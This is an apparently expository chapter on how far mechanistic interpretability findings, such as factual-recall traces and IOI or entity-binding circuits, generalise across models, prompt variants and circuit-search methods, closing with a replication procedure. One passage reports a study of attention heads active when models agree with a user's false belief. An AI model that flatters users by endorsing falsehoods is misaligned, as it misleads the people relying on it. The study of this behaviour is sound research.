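Suppose a full set of tests confirms a chain in GPT-2 XL where the middle MLPs at "Needle" supply the city and attention heads near layer 32 copy it to "downtown". The result describes one set of trained weights and one sentence pattern. The model might use other heads for a rephrased question, and a smaller model may have no layer 32. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a model as a combination of an architecture, a set of starting weights and a body of training data, and asks what justifies extending a finding to a model that differs in any of these.

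### Factual recall in seventeen models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the factual-recall traces in 17 models: five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models, and four Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The traces used samples of 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly. As in the original work, the researchers added noise to the subject and restored attention or MLP outputs.

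In most of the GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek's Qwen-based model of the same size, restoring early attention outputs at that token also had large effects.

Choe and colleagues then ran the severing test, freezing either the attention or the MLP outputs in the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect each model lost.

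| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, all four models depend on their MLPs, and the two Qwen-based models depend on attention least, which is the opposite of what restoration suggested. Choe and colleagues think that severing underestimates how much the models depend on attention because information can bypass the severed layers.

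They therefore tried a third test, adapted from Geva and colleagues. They set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate, here also counting words close in meaning to those in the Wikipedia paragraphs. Zeroing early MLP outputs lowered this rate substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while in the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention outputs did so too. They concluded that Qwen-based models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs.

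The knockout doesn't settle the disagreement, because it measures how many related words the model produces instead of the probability of the right answer. It also relies on zero ablation, which can do damage unrelated to the fact. All three results would make sense if early attention helped identify the subject and the MLPs then retrieved facts about it. Restoring the attention output would supply the subject's identity. Severing attention would have little effect on a vector that already contained that identity, but blocking attention from the start would keep the model from identifying the subject.

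When Choe and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that each subject was a single token, the Qwen-based models still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models. Attention therefore does more than join the parts of a name. It could still be passing on the subject's identity, because a head can attend to its own position and copy the token's clean embedding.

### Architecture, training or method?

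Choe and colleagues found no design feature that could explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B has wider MLPs than any of the Qwen models they compared, yet its recall still depends mainly on early MLPs. The Llama and Qwen models both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, so that doesn't explain the difference. Vocabulary size doesn't either, since Llama-3.2-1B's vocabulary is close in size to Qwen's but its trace is more like GPT's.

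DeepSeek's models generally resembled the models they started from, so the further training on R1's output probably didn't cause the difference. The remaining possible causes are the original training and some combination of design choices. The Qwen and Llama models differ in both, so the comparison can't separate them.

The seventeen models also provide fewer than seventeen independent tests, because eight of them are Qwen models or derive from one. The claim about Qwen therefore rests on a single family. There were also exceptions within families. GPT-2 Large showed a clear early attention effect, blocking early attention did obvious damage in Llama-3.2-3B, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model gave inconsistent results.

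Part of the difference may come from the method. Choe and colleagues report raw changes in probability, which depend on how far the noise lowers the answer's probability in each model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* instead divides each effect by the prompt's total effect. With this correction, the effect was mainly in the early MLPs in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and early attention had only a secondary effect in Qwen. The diffusion model Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, had the same secondary effect.

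The early attention effect therefore seems to be real in Qwen models, but the evidence that it is larger than the MLP effect is weak. Both studies used noise, which can exaggerate MLP peaks, so the next step would be to repeat the comparison with matched subjects instead of noise.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Even within one model, a circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* with IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks what one box contains. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the syntax (active or passive), the complexity (two people or three) or the domain (names or single letters) while keeping the task the same.

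For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They scored connections with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts, and kept the highest-scoring 5%. They measured faithfulness by the logit difference, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model.

They then tested each circuit on a related variant and compared it with that variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit fell short of the variant's own by more than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

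| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. About three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. Results for the other tasks ranged from sequence completion, where every pair transferred, to IOI, where only 3 of 21 did. Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

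Mixing variants in one dataset can hide these differences. Rai and colleagues showed this using two tasks that clearly need different circuits. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the entity-binding circuit's 0.60. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

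A faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms, and phrases such as "the IOI circuit" are broader than the evidence supports. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for particular IOI templates in GPT-2 small. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since prompts with similar scores may not share a mechanism.

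### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits can also look different but compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and A B C again, and must predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixed control, 75 in all.

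They compared circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

In Pythia-1.4B, repeating the search with a different sample of tokens from the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. Two circuits from the same band had a similarity index of 0.385, while circuits from different bands averaged 0.366.

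The circuits were nevertheless largely interchangeable. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. Using the tests, they correctly found separate mechanisms.

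The 86 pairs of variants that transferred in only one direction are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the seven pairs that failed in both. Makou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B but no reliable sign of different computations. Circuits for rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, while circuits for common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common tokens. Size can't explain the asymmetry that Rai and colleagues found, because their circuits all contained the same share of the model's connections. But a circuit may still omit connections that matter little for its own variant and more for another.

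A transfer test can also be too lenient. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### How stable is a discovered circuit?

If two searches on the same task return different circuits, a difference between two models may be noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

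Next, they used bootstrapping, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeating the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.561. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

Newly generated datasets gave more stable circuits than bootstrapping, with an index of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Bootstrapping may look worse partly because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. The result for paraphrases also excludes subject–verb agreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that circuits for that task depend strongly on wording. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially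 within each group but almost not at all between them. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. The results of Makou and colleagues suggest caution, since low overlap alone doesn't establish that the computations differ.

The choice of search method can have an even larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two gradient methods found IOI circuits that overlapped with a Jaccard index of just 0.071. However, the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in this model contained at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The comparison is therefore better evidence about unsuccessful searches than about the stability of good circuits.

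An index is also hard to interpret without knowing the circuits' sizes. Two random circuits that each contain a share p of a model's connections have an expected index of about p/(2 − p), or 0.18 for p = 30% and 0.026 for p = 5%. The circuits in Pythia-70M kept about 31% of connections, so some of their high overlap would occur by chance.

Better scoring can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a connection's activation, while Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step and add the results. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is the new method's score, but EAP-IG gives 1 × 1 = 1. Across fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped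 about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The circuits still differed between templates, and Wu and colleagues found little evidence that training sparser models would remove those differences.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, had more encouraging results. It searched for circuits of whole components in several model families, for IOI and the greater-than task. The Jaccard index across three random seeds was between 0.80 and 0.92 in all twelve cases, and every circuit did better than a random one of the same size. But measures of faithfulness could still disagree about a stable circuit. The IOI circuit in Pythia-1.4B scored 0.914 when the rest of the model received patched states and 0.542 when it received zeros.

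### What can correspond between two models

Layer 15 of GPT-2 XL is about a third of the way through its 48 layers, and a 12-layer model has no layer 15. Head numbers are even less useful for comparing models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 6 to have the same function in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data.

Relative depth is a simple but unreliable alternative. *Moir* reports that the factual-recall trace peaked at layer 14 of 36 (about 39% of the way through) in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B and at layer 4 of 32 (about 13%) in Llama-3.1-8B.

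Trott lists five kinds of correspondence. Two components may perform the same function, occupy a similar position, appear at a similar time in training, relate similarly to other components, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott considers shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same and treats the other four as additional evidence.

To see what holds across models in the simplest case, Trott compared nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Seeds of the same size shared an architecture and training data but had different starting weights. Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token at 16 points in training. In all the models, strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The locations of the heads that developed it varied more than the timing.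 In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, these heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so the shared starting time is more informative than these correlations. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the experiment does not establish that the heads have the same function in each model.

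In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Later in training, heads sometimes lost their roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also used similar algorithms, although larger models used more components.

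Components that perform the same function in different models can still affect the answer differently. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's counterparts of the negative name movers help the right answer instead of hurting it, because they suppress the wrong name more than the right one. The agreement across Pythia models is good evidence that size alone need not change an algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about other model families because the Pythia models share a training corpus and a basic design.

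When comparing causal chains across prompts or models, it is often most useful to match states by their place in the chain. A researcher can look for a state that depends on the subject and supplies the city to a later position, whichever layer it occurs in. Matching states this way let Arora and colleagues compare their order in seven models of different depths.

### Mapping a circuit from one model to another

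Another approach is to learn the correspondence. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, start with a vector s that contains an importance score for each head and MLP in a small model. A matrix W converts it into scores for the larger model's components, and a sigmoid function σ turns these into values between 0 and 1:

m = σ(sW)

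As in the joint search by Yan and colleagues, these values mix two states of each component, here the corrupted one (m = 0) and the clean one (m = 1). Gradient descent adjusts W to keep the model's predictions close to those of the clean run, with a penalty that keeps m small. Because the same W must work for several tasks, it can't just store one circuit.

The researchers measured success by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Mappings from Llama-3 1B to Llama-3 3B, trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth, scored 0.44 on average. An untrained random mapping scored 0.25, and searching the larger model directly scored 0.38. The next table shows results for multiple-choice questions across several pairs of models. Its last column, calculated from the researchers' scores, shows what share of the gap between the random mapping and the direct search the learned mapping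 closed.

| Models | Random mapping | Best learned mapping | Direct search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

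Shao and colleagues report higher recovery for the harder pairs, such as 28% for the first Qwen pair, because they divide the learned score by the direct one without subtracting the random baseline. The 1B-to-3B result looks successful partly because it is compared with direct search, which did much worse in the 3B model than in the 8B one. The test set for this task had only 50 questions.

In the controls from 1B to 3B, matching layers by relative depth did no better than the random mapping on any of the six tasks. Shuffling the small model's scores reduced performance on every task, but on one set of easier science questions the shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the mapping trained on other tasks. Some of the mapping's success there must therefore come from finding components that are useful in the larger model regardless of the small model's circuit.

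A successful mapping also doesn't show that a particular head corresponds to another. The matrix for this pair has about 370,000 entries, and training it requires many interventions on the larger model. The mapping can produce a useful list of components to test, but the links between them still have to be tested separately.

### A procedure for replication

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, shows how a claim can apply to models of very different depths. Pandey asked whether the same heads matter when a model agrees with a user's false belief and when it evaluates a false statement. The comparison is within each model, so no layer in one model has to match a layer in another. In a model with N heads, Pandey took the top √N for each task, so about one head would overlap by chance. Across twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two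 sets shared 40% to 87% of their heads.

Ablating the shared heads affected behaviour in smaller models, but at 70 billion parameters it did not show that the heads were necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy and relies on other interventions at that size. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require finding the backup components and ablating them together with the shared heads.

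A replication of the Space Needle chain could proceed as follows:

1. State the hypothesis without layer numbers, and fix the thresholds before seeing the test results. For example, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token should recover at least 15% of the logit difference, and ablating them should remove at least half of the city signal from the heads that read the subject. A separate set of prompts can be used to choose the layers in each model.
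2. Change the prompts in stages, starting with new landmarks in the same template, then new templates, then other kinds of fact. Report each stage separately, because an average can hide a failure.
3. Change one property of the model at a time where possible. Start with other random seeds, then other sizes, then other families. If the chain already varies between seeds, a difference between Llama and Qwen need not come from their architectures.
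4. Repeat the main measurements with a second kind of corruption, and use the same normalised score in every model.
5. In each model, compare the result with random components of the same type and number in the same layers, and with components that matter for another task.
6. Resample the prompts to estimate uncertainty. If the search selects a circuit, repeat the entire search on each resampled dataset. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose at least 100 such repetitions and an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.
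7. Report every model and prompt set tested, including those where the chain did not appear.

A failure is weaker evidence when the sample is small. Suppose restoring the early MLPs recovers 20% of the logit difference on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error is 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 26%. This interval includes the 15% threshold, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 17% to 23%, entirely above the threshold.

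Testing more prompts reduces uncertainty about the model tested, but not about the rest of its model family. Testing 10,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B would not show whether other Qwen models behave the same way. Five models that share most of their training data also don't count as five independent cases.

If a trace fails to replicate because the model can't correctly predict where the Space Needle is, the result doesn't test the hypothesis. Even when the model predicts the location correctly, the early MLPs and the later heads may both affect the answer without the heads depending on the MLPs. This would replicate the finding that those states matter, but not the link between them.
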